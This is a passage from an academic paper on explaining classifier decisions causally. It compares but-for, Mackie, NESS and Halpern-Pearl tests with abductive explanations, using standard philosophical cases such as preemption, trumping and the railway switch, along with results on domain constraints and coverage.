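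People may be less sure about overdetermination than this suggests. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) describes two palace guards who throw scimitars that pierce an intruder's heart at the same moment. He thinks each throw seems to lose a little of its causal status because of the other. He suggests removing every inessential detail from the sufficient conditions until they mention only a scimitar striking the heart, a condition that either throw satisfies. AXps can't be this vague, because each lists particular features. The nearest equivalent is the prime implicate L ∨ M, which is necessary and sufficient for the fire and doesn't single out either source.

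### Preemption

In *preemption*, one potential cause brings about the outcome and stops a backup from doing so. Hart and Honoré's example is a desert traveller with two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen, the other drains it, and the traveller dies of thirst. Most people would say that draining the canteen killed him and the poison did not, because he never drank it.

He dies if either the poisoning (P) or the draining (D) happens, so f = P ∨ D. The dry forest case has the same function and the same verdicts. Neither enemy caused the death under the but-for test or Mackie's requirements, but both did under the other two tests.

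Mackie accepted the first answer. According to Strevens, he argued in 1974 that if a criminal organization has a second team ready, the first team's crime does not cause the outcome. He called the crime only a *producing cause*, meaning that it helped determine exactly how the outcome came about. Strevens thinks this label does little to make up for denying that the crime is a cause, since a heavy bystander's gravitational pull also slightly affects exactly how someone dies.

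A backup can even remove every cause. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, also by Beckers, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while his supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if he loses his nerve. The victim dies if the trainee shoots (T) or the supervisor shoots (S), and the supervisor shoots exactly when the trainee doesn't (S = ¬T). If T is the only feature, f becomes T ∨ ¬T, which is always true. The only AXp is then the empty set, so nothing counts as a cause of the death. If the supervisor's readiness R is also a feature, f becomes T ∨ R, and the NESS causes are the trainee's shot and the supervisor's mere readiness.

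In the traveller's case the draining stops the poison early on. In *late* preemption, the backup runs almost to the end. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Write ST and BT for the throws, SH and BH for the hits, and BS for the shattering of the bottle:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH.

If the two throws are the features, one has to eliminate the hits:

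BS = ST ∨ (BT ∧ ¬ST) = ST ∨ BT.

The AXps are {ST} and {BT}, so Billy's throw is a cause under the NESS test and part of a cause under the modified definition. The last simplification removes ¬ST, the only remaining sign that Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. BT ∧ ¬ST is an implicant but not a prime one, because Billy's throw guarantees a broken bottle whether or not Suzy throws. Minimality normally keeps unnecessary conditions out of an explanation, but here it removes the condition that would have ruled out Billy's throw as a cause.

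No other test that uses only the function and the instance could do better. Swapping Suzy and Billy leaves ST ∨ BT unchanged, so such a test must count both throws as causes or neither. Halpern points out that a model with only the throws cannot distinguish this case from one where both rocks hit at the same time, in which both throws would be causes.

Eliminating intermediate steps can also hide a real cause. In an example from Strevens, a prince throws a cannonball that will miss a jar, and his grandmother throws one that will hit it. The balls collide, hers flies off, and his bounces into the jar and breaks it. Write X for the prince's throw and Y for his grandmother's. His ball hits if both throw, and hers hits if only she throws, so

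f = (X ∧ Y) ∨ (¬X ∧ Y) = Y.

The prince's throw is in no AXp, although it was his ball that broke the jar.

### Omissions

A failure to act can also be a cause. Halpern describes a patient who is still ill on Tuesday because his doctor forgot to treat him on Monday. With Boolean features, an AXp can include an omission (¬T) just as it can include an act (T). The difficulty is that too many omissions could count as causes.

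Suppose the hospital has 100 doctors, and Tᵢ means that doctor i treats the patient. He remains ill if

¬T₁ ∧ ¬T₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬T₁₀₀.

The only AXp contains all 100 doctors' omissions, and each is a but-for cause, because any of the doctors could have cured the patient. Most people would blame only the doctor assigned to him, but all four tests wrongly count the other 99 omissions as causes too.

Halpern notes that one can leave the other doctors out of the model. But people who explain a classifier usually have to take its features as given. If a bank accepted any employed applicant who met one of 100 further conditions, and an employed applicant met none of them, each unmet condition would be a but-for cause of the rejection.

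### Trumping

A major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance, and he does. The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and David Lewis hold that only the major's order caused the advance, because orders from a higher rank trump those from a lower one. Beckers describes this as the majority opinion.

If each officer can only order an advance or stay silent, the corporal advances when M ∨ S, and the two orders are tied like the lightning and the match. *What caused what?* (2017) uses a version in which the corporal can shoot, and each officer can do nothing (0), order him to shoot (1) or order him to halt (2). The rule is then

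C = (M = 1) ∨ (S = 1 ∧ M ≠ 2).

Both officers order the corporal to shoot. The major's order still guarantees that he will, but the sergeant's no longer does, because the major could have ordered a halt. The only AXp is therefore {M}. It is also the only CXp, since the corporal would not have shot if the major had ordered a halt. The major's order is now the only cause under all four tests.

The tie breaks only because the major could have ordered a halt, though nobody gave that order. If only the sergeant could order a halt, his order to shoot would still be sufficient alone, and the tie would remain. Yet people presumably choose the major because of his rank, and his rank would be just as good a reason if he could never order a halt.

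The sergeant is in the same position as the guarantor in the earlier lending example, so the modified definition excludes him as a cause only in Halpern and Pass's wording. *What caused what?* reports that the original and updated versions do count the sergeant's order as a cause.

### Bogus prevention and matching cases

An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in it, and the victim drinks it and survives. A stands for the poison and B for the antidote. The victim survives if ¬A ∨ B, and the instance is A = 0, B = 1. The AXps are {A} and {B}, since the absence of poison guarantees survival and so does the antidote. The antidote is therefore a NESS cause of the survival, but as Halpern says, most people would deny that it is a cause.

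The but-for test gives the right answer about the antidote, but only for the same reason it gives the wrong answer about the match. If N stands for "no poison", the function is N ∨ B and both features are present, as in the dry forest.

The point holds for any classifier. Suppose that renaming the features, their values and the classes turns one classifier and instance into another. The definitions of AXps and CXps depend only on which inputs agree with the instance on which features, and on which inputs have its class. Renaming preserves both, so the AXps and CXps of the two cases match. Any test that uses only the function and the instance must then also give matching verdicts.

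Five of the stories match in this way: the dry forest, the traveller, Suzy and Billy, the officers with two options each, and the antidote. People count both factors as causes of the fire, but only one factor in each case as the cause of the traveller's death, the broken bottle and the corporal's advance. By symmetry, a test must count both factors as causes in all five stories, or neither in any of them. Counting both is right only for the fire, while counting neither correctly excludes the antidote but wrongly excludes Suzy's throw as well.

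### Adding the intermediate steps

Halpern handles the Suzy and Billy case by keeping variables for the hits in the model. Under the modified definition, one can hold BH at its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause by itself. If only Billy doesn't throw, the bottle still breaks, whichever variables one holds at their actual values. Since Suzy's throw is already a cause, the pair of throws is no longer minimal, and Billy's throw is not part of any cause.

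The traveller's case works the same way if the model records whether he drinks the poison. For the officers, Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* adds a variable for the sergeant's effective order, which is 0 whenever the major gives an order. Then only the major's order causes the advance, and this result no longer depends on whether the major could have ordered a retreat.

Halpern concludes that in any case of preemption, a model can show which event was the cause only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which event it was. In court, this might be the side on which a bullet entered the body. He also considers a variable that directly records whose rock broke the bottle, but thinks this borders on cheating, because whoever sets its value must already know the cause.

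Researchers have begun to use this method in explainable AI. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) applies it to networks of arguments that attack each other, in which an argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected. In one example, either of two arguments can protect a conclusion, but the first also blocks a step that the second relies on. Removing the first argument unblocks that step, so the conclusion is still accepted and the first argument fails the but-for test. If we remove the first argument but keep the step blocked, as it actually was, the conclusion is no longer accepted, so the first argument counts as a cause.

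Beckers instead applies the NESS test to one equation at a time. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, C = c is a *direct NESS cause* of E = e if

- C = c and some other actual values W = w together guarantee e in the equation for E, whatever the remaining variables are, and
- W = w alone does not guarantee e.

In classifier terms, C = c is in some AXp of that one equation. C = c is a *NESS cause* of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes connects them. Beckers argues that Wright intended this, because Wright requires the conditions to be sufficient by causal laws, which run in one direction, and an equation combines several such laws. If features determine the class in a single step, the chain has only one link and the definition reduces to the ordinary NESS test.

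Suzy's throw directly causes her hit, and her hit directly causes the shattering. Billy's rock does not hit, and the only AXp for BH = 0 is Suzy's hit, so his throw is not a cause of the shattering. The trainee's shot is also a cause, since T is an AXp in the equation T ∨ S.

Halpern had earlier formalized the NESS test by requiring sufficiency over the whole model. Beckers objects that this gives the wrong result when the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. Her shot is a but-for cause of the death, but under Halpern's version it is not a cause, because the victim dies in every context the model allows and so no shot is needed to guarantee the death.

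But chains can also count too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Because she doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, which allows his to hit, so her not throwing is a NESS cause of the shattering. Beckers considers this unacceptable. A medical example from Halpern has the same problem. A patient needs one dose of a drug, but two would kill him. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't, and he lives. Monday's dose caused Tuesday's omission, and the omission kept him alive, so the chain makes Monday's dose a cause of his survival, even though he would have lived without it.

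Beckers's *Counterfactual NESS* definition therefore also requires that C = c lead to the effect along some path of intermediate variables, and that C have another possible value that would not have led to the effect along that path or part of it. Suzy's throw works through SH alone. If she hadn't thrown, the effect would have come through SH and BH together, a path that is not part of the actual one, so her throw is a cause. In the case where she doesn't throw, the actual path runs through SH and BH. Throwing would have worked through SH, which is part of that path, so her not throwing is not a cause. Monday's dose is not a cause either, because leaving it out would have ruled out a double dose directly.

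Another of Beckers's examples has the same structure as a bank program that flags applicants without debts and accepts anyone who has either the flag or both debts and a guarantor. For an applicant with a guarantor and no debts, the lack of debts is a cause under the chain version and the guarantor is not, which seems right. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the guarantor is part of a cause, because the applicant would have been rejected with debts and no guarantor, while either change alone would have made no difference. Under the Counterfactual NESS definition, not even the lack of debts is a cause. If the applicant had debts, the guarantor rule would apply directly, and a direct connection counts as part of every path. So none of the three definitions is best in every case.

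Adding intermediate steps doesn't remove the problem of matching cases either. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock call it the problem of isomorphism and argue that it affects any account that uses only the structural equations. In one of Halpern's examples of the problem, an assistant bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. The assistant's friend Buddy then adds poison so that the assistant will seem to have foiled a murder. Buddy would not have added the poison without the antidote. If B means that the assistant adds the antidote and N means that there is no poison, the victim survives if B ∨ N, and N = ¬B.

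The same equations describe the trainee and his supervisor, so if the trainee's shot caused the death, the antidote must have caused the survival, although the victim was never in danger. If B is the only feature, survival is certain and has no cause, so adding the intermediate step makes the verdict worse in this case. A similar problem arises with the colliding cannonballs, where intermediate steps make the prince's throw a cause. The equations for that case also describe a railway switch between two tracks to the same station, and many philosophers deny that the switch causes the train's arrival.

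### Causal instead of logical entailment

Strevens thinks Mackie's account can handle most preemption cases without counterfactuals. He drops Mackie's fourth requirement, so a cause only has to be a non-redundant part of some set of true conditions that entails the effect. Suppose the prince breaks a jar just before his grandmother's ball arrives. Her throw would be sufficient to break the jar only if it were still standing when the ball got there. It wasn't, so her throw belongs to no suitable set and is not a cause.

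This defence does not apply to ST ∨ BT, because Billy's throw guarantees a broken bottle whatever state the bottle is in when his rock arrives. Strevens separately discusses a similar case, in which a grandmother resolves to break a jar in ten minutes if it is still whole, and a prince breaks it before then. Her resolution entails that the jar will break whether or not the prince breaks it, so the resolution passes the test even though she never throws anything.

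Strevens replaces logical entailment with *causal entailment*, in which every step from the conditions to the effect must correspond to a link in the causal process that produced the effect. The conditions must also identify things that help to produce the effect whenever the conditions hold. The resolution fails this second requirement because it doesn't help to produce the effect if the prince comes first. Billy's throw fails it for the same reason, whereas Suzy's throw meets it because her rock breaks the bottle whenever she throws.

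The change also blocks a logical trick. Suppose a vizier's poison killed the sultan, and a servant had sneezed earlier that day. The trick replaces "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two true statements: "the servant sneezed" and "either the servant did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". The death still follows, but deriving it now requires the sneeze. Causal entailment excludes the sneeze because no physical process corresponds to the step that uses it. The trick fails for classifiers anyway, since an AXp can contain only feature values, not invented disjunctions.

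Restricting the possible inputs can cause a related problem for classifiers. Strevens retells Mackie's example of two horns, one on each side of the Bosphorus, that always sound together. Each calls the troops on its own side, who cannot hear the other horn. The Asian troops assemble exactly when the Asian horn sounds (A), so f = A. The European horn (R) always sounds with it, so the constraint is κ = (A ↔ R). Gorji and Rubin would take the prime implicants of κ → f, which is equivalent to A ∨ R. R then becomes a sufficient reason for the Asian troops to assemble, but causal entailment excludes it.

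The antidote also seems to fail Strevens's requirement, because unpoisoned coffee gives it nothing to neutralize. The match does help to start the fire, so his account can separate the two cases even though their equations match. It can do so because it also uses facts about causal influence, which Strevens takes as given and expects the laws of physics to supply. He leaves omissions for another occasion, so the hundred doctors remain a problem.

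### Adding what is normal

Halpern handles matching cases by adding information about what is normal. A *world* assigns a value to every variable, and some worlds are more normal than others. When one checks whether changing a suspected cause would change the outcome, the changed world must be at least as normal as the actual one.

A forest with neither lightning nor an arsonist is more normal than one with both, so the lightning and the arsonist's match remain causes. The antidote can be a cause only if we consider a world where the coffee is poisoned and there is no antidote. People do not normally poison coffee, and if that world is less normal than the actual one, the antidote is not a cause.

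Whether the antidote counts as a cause depends on how the worlds are ranked. In 2008 Halpern gave rank 0 to coffee with neither substance, rank 1 to coffee with one and rank 2 to coffee with both, and allowed any world whose rank was no higher than that of the actual world. He concluded that the antidote is not a cause. But his rule still allows it to be one, because the actual world, with only the antidote, and the world with only the poison both have rank 1, unless one ranks poison as more abnormal. In a later version, Halpern used an ordering in which two worlds can be incomparable. The world with only the poison is then not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote is not a cause.

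His ranking for the hundred doctors works as intended. It gives rank 1 to a world where the assigned doctor treats the patient, rank 2 to the actual world, where nobody does, and rank 3 to a world where some other doctor treats the patient. Only the change to the rank 1 world is allowable, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause. Buddy's case works too, because he would not normally poison coffee that contained no antidote.

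A normality ranking can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's if the model contains only their throws. The relevant world for either throw is the one where nobody throws, so the ranking must allow both as causes or exclude both. The same is true of the traveller's two enemies and of the officers with two options each.

Halpern acknowledges the worry that a ranking gives the modeller too much freedom, since one can reject almost any causal claim by treating the necessary change as abnormal. He replies that psychologists have identified some of what makes an event seem normal, including its frequency, moral rules and conventions. The law also supplies standards. When a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court may treat the belt as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the law required, but blame the circumstances if it met the standard.

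Gorji and Rubin's constraints take the same idea to an extreme by excluding some inputs altogether. If poisoned coffee were impossible, survival would be certain, and neither the antidote nor the absence of poison would cause it.

### What can a classifier's user know?

A user who can only submit inputs and see the resulting classes can at best learn the function f. Knowing f lets the user test further values of a feature, such as an order to halt. The user can also rank the inputs, for instance by how common each kind of applicant is, but f does not supply a ranking. Neither f nor a ranking can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

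With access to the program, one can follow the intermediate steps. Suppose the bank's program first checks whether an applicant is an employed man and, if so, accepts him immediately. Otherwise, it checks whether the applicant is an employed owner:

R₁ = E ∧ M

R₂ = E ∧ P ∧ ¬R₁

accept = R₁ ∨ R₂.

For the man with the job and the house, the first check succeeds and preempts the second. Under the modified definition and both of Beckers's versions, his job and his sex are causes of the acceptance, but his house is not. If the program made the checks in the opposite order, his house would be a cause and his sex would not, even though both programs compute the same f.

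People care about the order of events in the rock case, but order can be misleading in a lending decision. The bank could remove sex from the causes of this man's acceptance by swapping the two checks, without changing how it treats anyone. A regulator therefore has good reason to look at the AXps of f as well as the program's steps.

A neural network usually computes all its units on every input, so it doesn't skip checks in this way. Some units can still suppress others, but the analyst has to decide which units or groups of units count as steps, and the causes may depend on that decision. Strevens's account requires the same access, with the program's operations replacing the laws of physics.

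All the verdicts in the table below are based only on the function and the instance. The last column lists information that would make the NESS verdict agree with common judgement.

| Case | Function and instance | AXps | But-for and Mackie | NESS and modified Halpern-Pearl (parts of causes) | Common judgement | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, both needed | L ∧ M; both present | {L, M} | both | both | both | none |
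| Fire, either enough | L ∨ M; both present | {L}, {M} | neither | both | both | none |
| Poisoned and drained canteen | P ∨ D; both present | {P}, {D} | neither | both | draining | intermediate steps |
| Trainee and supervisor | T ∨ ¬T; T present | ∅ | none | none | trainee's shot | intermediate steps |
| Suzy and Billy | ST ∨ BT; both present | {ST}, {BT} | neither | both | Suzy's throw | intermediate steps |
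| Colliding cannonballs | Y; X and Y present | {Y} | grandmother's throw | grandmother's throw | both throws | intermediate steps |
| Hundred doctors | ¬T₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬T₁₀₀; nobody treats | all 100 omissions together | all 100 | all 100 | assigned doctor's omission | what is normal |
| Officers, two options each | M ∨ S; both order an advance | {M}, {S} | neither | both | major's order | a further option for the major, or intermediate steps |
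| Officers, halt possible | (M = 1) ∨ (S = 1 ∧ M ≠ 2); both order him to shoot | {M} | major's order | major's order | major's order | none |
| Antidote without poison | ¬A ∨ B; A absent, B present | {A}, {B} | neither | both | not the antidote | what is normal, or causal influence |

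## Should every prime implicant count as a causal claim?

A function can have more prime implicants than are needed to express it. Darwiche and Hirth keep the superfluous ones because each is a sufficient reason for some decisions. Philosophers who revised Mackie's theory discard them because they think a superfluous combination cannot be a cause. The same decision by the same classifier can therefore be assigned different causes under the two policies.

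### The railway switch

Two tracks lead to the same station, and a switch determines which one a train takes. Let A mean that the switch points to the left track, B that the left track is clear, and C that the right track is clear. The train arrives if

f = (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C).

This formula has the same form as the one Darwiche and Hirth use to illustrate a redundant prime implicant. Here the redundant one is B ∧ C. If both tracks are clear, the train arrives whichever way the switch points.

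Suppose the switch points left and both tracks are clear. The AXps are {A, B} and {B, C}, so C is a cause of the arrival under the NESS test. A *minimal theory* is a disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions that is equivalent to the outcome and has no redundant disjuncts. The only minimal theory here is the formula above, and only its disjunct A ∧ B is true of this train. If causes must come from that disjunct, the switch and the left track caused the arrival and the right track did not. Most people would probably agree, since the train never used the right track.

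### Why regularity theorists drop redundant combinations

Regularity theories, such as Mackie's, define causation by patterns in what actually happens. In *Boolean Difference-Making*, Baumgartner and Falk credit Graßhoff and May (2001) with the claim that only minimal theories can be read causally.

Sufficient and necessary conditions can include factors that are causally irrelevant. Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality*, supposes that a high national product, strong left parties and a low proportion of foreigners are together sufficient for a high level of education in a country. Adding a blond prime minister leaves the combination sufficient, although the hair colour has no effect on education. Likewise, a necessary disjunction remains necessary whatever alternatives one adds to it. Baumgartner therefore applies the same test as Coincidence Analysis, which requires a cause to make a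 difference in at least one case where the rest of its combination is present and all the alternative combinations are absent.

C cannot make a difference as part of B ∧ C. If B is present and A ∧ B is absent, the switch must point right (¬A). Adding C then also completes ¬A ∧ C, so an alternative combination is present.

Baumgartner and Falk use a city's power supply to show why this matters. The city has power if its wind farm is running and the wind blows, or if its nuclear plant is running. An alarm sounds if either plant is out of operation. When the alarm is silent, both plants must be running, so the city has power. Silence is therefore minimally sufficient for power and counts as a cause under Mackie's original theory. The requirement that no disjunct be redundant excludes it, because the nuclear plant is running whenever the alarm is silent, so the two real sources already account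 for every case in which the city has power. Silence does not account for every case, since the city can have power while the alarm is sounding.

Like the earlier objection about spurious regularities, this argument has much less force for a classifier, because one can test it on input combinations that never occur in practice. If a program takes the plants, the wind and the alarm as inputs and predicts power by the rule just given, it will predict no power for a silent alarm and two idle plants. Silence is therefore not an implicant and does not need to be removed.

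This holds for any Boolean classifier f whose inputs can all be tested. If a literal x occurs in some prime implicant of f, then, as shown earlier, f accepts some input with x but rejects the input that differs only in x. Every minimal theory has a disjunct that is true of the accepted input. This disjunct must contain x, or it would be true of the rejected input too. Every minimal theory therefore contains every literal that occurs in any prime implicant. Dropping redundant combinations never removes a factor from the list of possible causes. It only changes how the factors are grouped, and so which of them count as causes of a particular decision.

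### What a shorter list leaves out

The explanation of the train's arrival is misleading without {B, C}. With both AXps, the minimal hitting sets are {B} and {A, C}. These correctly imply that an obstacle on the left track would have stopped the train, and that resetting the switch would have stopped it only if there had also been an obstacle on the right track. If {A, B} were the only AXp, {A} would be a hitting set, which would falsely imply that resetting the switch alone would have stopped the train. A dispatcher who wants to know whether it is safe to reset the switch needs the combination {B, C}, which the minimal theory omits.

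The minimal theory also matches the train's route only because someone wrote f as a description of two routes. Suppose a program computes the same f by first checking whether both tracks are clear. If they are, it returns "arrives", and it reads the switch only if they are not. For the same input, this program relies on B and C without reading A, yet the minimal theory still includes A ∧ B. This is consistent with Baumgartner's view that Boolean methods look for difference-makers, not the physical connection between cause and effect, and that other aspects of causation may need other methods. But even after removing redundancy, we still have to examine the program's steps to find out which inputs it relied on.

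### Functions with several minimal theories

Sometimes there is more than one way to remove the redundancy. Imagine an alarm that sounds unless three yes-or-no sensors, A, B and C, all give the same reading. It has six prime implicants, because any two sensors can disagree in two ways. Two minimal theories have three disjuncts each:

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (C ∧ ¬A)

(A ∧ ¬C) ∨ (C ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬A).

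Three others have four disjuncts, for example (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬A) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (C ∧ ¬B). None of the five has a redundant part.

Suppose A reads "yes" and B and C read "no". According to the first formula above, the alarm sounds because A disagrees with B. According to the second, it sounds because A disagrees with C. But B and C have the same reading and play the same role in the function, so there is no reason to call only one of them a cause. The AXps are {A, B} and {A, C}, so B and C each appear in one. A is the only but-for cause because only A appears in both.

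Baumgartner and Falk argue that a regularity theory must assume that the world's causal structure is not ambiguous, and they expect the world to be complex enough for this to hold. Scientists can reasonably hope so, because they can measure further factors and may find one that resolves an ambiguity. But a classifier has a fixed set of features, so if its function has several minimal theories, no further measurement can rule any of them out, and anyone who insists on a single theory has to choose arbitrarily.

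The regularity theorists Baumgartner and Falk identify another kind of redundancy. They show that when we join the minimal theories of several outcomes into a single causal structure, an entire theory can be redundant even though it has no redundant parts. They conclude that we can't build a structure with several effects from separate accounts of each effect. This problem doesn't arise for a classifier that returns only one yes-or-no answer.

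Zhang and Zhang argue for an even stricter condition. They say that the reasons for replacing Mackie's condition with the current one also support theirs, and that what it adds has a well-established counterpart in probabilistic causal models. Minimality conditions for such models typically reject a model if one with fewer causal links would fit the same probabilities.

A simple Boolean analogue, which is only an illustration and not Zhang and Zhang's own formulation, shows how such a condition could work. A lamp is on exactly when two switches, A and B, are in different positions, and an indicator C always shows the position of the first switch. Then

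(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (B ∧ ¬C)

is a minimal theory of the lamp being on. It has no redundant conjunct or disjunct, but it cites three factors when the two switches would be enough. A condition that also minimized the set of factors would reject it. It would still allow a theory that cites only the indicator and the second switch, so it could not establish which factor is the real cause. It would also make no difference for a classifier whose inputs can all be tested, because all the minimal theories of such a classifier contain the same literals.

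### Combinations that nobody has observed

So far every combination of feature values has had a known outcome. Social scientists rarely have that luxury. Suppose a researcher studies whether strong unions (A) and a left-wing government (B) lead to generous pensions, and finds the following (invented) pattern:

| A | B | Generous pensions? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no cases |
| 0 | 1 | no |
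| 0 | 0 | no |

The row 10 is a logical remainder. Qualitative Comparative Analysis offers three ways to deal with it, which lead to three types of solution.

- The *complex* or conservative solution uses only the observed rows, as if the remainder lacked the outcome. The result is A ∧ B.
- The *parsimonious* solution assumes whatever makes the formula shortest. If countries in row 10 had generous pensions, rows 11 and 10 would merge, and the result is A.
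- The *intermediate* solution makes that assumption only if existing theory supports it. If the researcher expects left-wing governments to raise pensions, she has no grounds for assuming that pensions would be generous without one, so B stays. If she expects such governments to cut pensions, unions should do at least as well without one, and B goes.

With more conditions there are many remainders, and theory may support using only some of them. An intermediate solution can then be shorter than the complex one and longer than the parsimonious one.

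Baumgartner reports that many researchers settle for intermediate solutions because parsimonious ones often need a large number of assumptions that are difficult or impossible to justify. They treat parsimony as a convenience, worth having if it needs few such assumptions. He thinks this is a mistake if the aim is to find causes. In every observed case, A alone is sufficient for generous pensions, so B can be deleted from A ∧ B. No two observed countries differ only in B and in their pensions. The data therefore do not show that B makes a difference, and including it in the formula adds a causal claim that they do not support. In his view, only a parsimonious solution can be read causally, though he accepts that longer ones can be useful for describing data.

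QCA users must therefore either make assumptions they may not believe or give up the causal reading. Baumgartner blames the Quine-McCluskey procedure, which can remove B only by merging row 11 with row 10 and so has to assign an outcome to a row with no cases. Coincidence Analysis instead deletes B and checks whether A is still sufficient in the observed cases, so it needs no assumption about rows with no cases.

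Defenders of intermediate solutions reply that the shorter, parsimonious solution is riskier. According to that solution, strong unions are enough for generous pensions, but nobody has seen a country with strong unions and no left-wing government. If such a country had poor pensions, the parsimonious solution would be false, while the complex one would still be correct. On this view, a researcher who calls a combination sufficient should mean that it would produce the outcome in new cases, not just that it fits the old ones.

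Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. Assuming that the other three rows are reliable and complete, the claims depend on the missing row as follows:

| Claim | If row 10 would have the outcome | If row 10 would not |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together are enough | true | true |
| A alone is enough | true | false |
| A is a cause | true | true |
| B is a cause | false | true |

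The complex solution can safely be read as a statement of what is sufficient, and the parsimonious solution as a list of causes. Swapping these readings is risky. The reply to Baumgartner therefore works against the claim that unions are sufficient, but not against the claim that unions are a cause. To be a causal explanation, an AXp has to satisfy both readings, because it is supposed to guarantee the class and have no redundant members. It can do so only if someone knows what happens in row 10.

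### Inputs that cannot occur

A classifier usually gives an answer even for inputs that a domain constraint rules out. Let f = A ∧ B, and suppose that A implies B, so no real instance has A without B. *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) gives the example of a medical dataset in which A means "is pregnant" and B means "is a woman". Without the constraint, the only abductive explanation (AXp) for a patient with both features is {A, B}. With the constraint, Gorji and Rubin's method shortens it to {A}, because being pregnant guarantees being a woman. But one can still enter a patient who is pregnant and not a woman (A = 1, B = 0), and f will return 0.

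The options closely match those of QCA, with one addition. If κ is the constraint:

| Treatment of row 10 | In QCA | For a classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| as lacking the outcome | complex solution | prime implicants of κ ∧ f | A ∧ B |
| as whatever gives the shortest result | parsimonious solution | prime implicants of κ → f | A |
| look at the answer | needs a new case | prime implicants of f | A ∧ B |

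Gorji and Rubin choose κ → f and prove that none of the variations they consider gives more succinct reasons. They deliberately ignore the classifier's answers to impossible inputs, requiring that two classifiers that differ only on those inputs receive the same explanations. In QCA, the parsimonious solution fills a gap in what the researcher knows, whereas Gorji and Rubin's method disregards answers that are available.

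Whether an explanation can leave out a feature implied by a constraint depends on how firmly the constraint holds. In another of Gorji and Rubin's examples, a company uses a learned classifier f to select computer science graduates for interview. One successful candidate took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic or Knowledge Representation. The only AXp of f for this candidate consists of the absence of Logic and the presence of both Probability and Artificial Intelligence. The constrained version omits Probability because the university requires it for anyone taking Artificial Intelligence. But f would reject the same candidate without Probability, so taking it was a but-for cause of the interview. If the university waived the requirement for one student, the shorter reason would no longer guarantee an interview.

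Other constraints cannot fail so easily. Gorji and Rubin also trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict their condition after six months, with about 76 per cent accuracy. The data recorded age in seven yes-or-no features, one for each age group, so exactly one had to be true. For one patient, the path through the tree tested five conditions. The only AXp of f had four: the patient was not in age group 6, was not in age group 7, and had particular results for motor response and pupils. Taking the constraint into account gave a second reason with three conditions, in which "age group 1" replaced the two negative ones.

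Gorji and Rubin see no basis for preferring either reason without further assumptions, since one is shorter and the other applies to more patients. Asking what caused the program's output does give a basis, because "age group 1" is in no AXp of f and so is not a NESS cause of that output. It appears in the shorter reason only because a patient in group 1 cannot also be in group 6 or 7. An analyst who treated age as one feature with seven values would avoid the choice, because taking a patient out of group 1 would then mean putting them in another group.

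Using the constraints can shorten the reasons considerably. Gorji and Rubin looked at 5,440 inputs to this tree that had no reason with one or two conditions. With the constraints, the share whose shortest reason had three conditions rose from 27 to 56 per cent, and the share that needed five fell from 44 to 7 per cent.

Their experiment with noughts and crosses shows that a reason can guarantee a verdict without being anything like its cause. They trained a decision tree to recognize finished boards on which X has three in a row, and it was right 93 per cent of the time. On one board, X fills the top row and O has the two bottom corners. When the constraints include the rules about taking turns, one sufficient reason for the verdict that X has won is that O has the bottom right corner while the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty. This reason includes no square held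 by X, and nobody would say that X won because O took a corner. It is still logically correct, because O could not have won such a game and the board is not full enough for a draw.

A reason that holds only under a constraint describes the instances that can occur. It may be the most useful reason to give a doctor, who will never meet the patients the constraint excludes. The prime implicants of f itself are the better choice for a claim about what affects the program's output, as long as someone can run the program on every input.

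### Choosing the explanation that covers most cases

Constraints can also make irrelevant features look like reasons. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier accepts an instance exactly when the first of two features is absent. The constraint is that the first feature never occurs without the second, so the absence of the second guarantees acceptance. When both are absent, the absence of the second therefore counts as an explanation, although the classifier ignores that feature.

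The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that reads only its last feature, under a constraint that makes this feature true exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features, the threshold is ten of the other 20. If all the features are true, each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten of those 20 is an explanation, and so is the last feature alone.

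Cooper and Amgoud's solution uses *coverage*, the set of possible instances that an explanation applies to. They reject an explanation if another one guarantees the same class and covers the same instances and more. In the example with two features, the absence of the first covers two instances and the absence of the second covers only one of them, so they keep only the first. In the example with 21 features, the single feature that the classifier uses covers everything that the 184,756 combinations cover, so it replaces them all.

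Coverage doesn't track causes in general, even though these results look like a recovery of the real causes. Suppose a bank's program accepts anyone with a job or property, and a broker who handles all the applications ticks the forms of exactly those people. The program never reads the tick. For an applicant with a job and no property, the job and the tick are both explanations, but the job covers only employed applicants, while the tick covers everyone who is accepted. Under Cooper and Amgoud's definition, the tick therefore remains an explanation and the job does not, although the job is the only cause of the program's decision under any of the tests.

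When two features always have the same value, their coverage is equal and neither eliminates the other. Cooper and Amgoud define a *preferred* explanation, which keeps only one explanation from each group with equal coverage. The two horns on the Bosphorus always sound together, so this definition could keep either one as the reason the Asian troops assemble.

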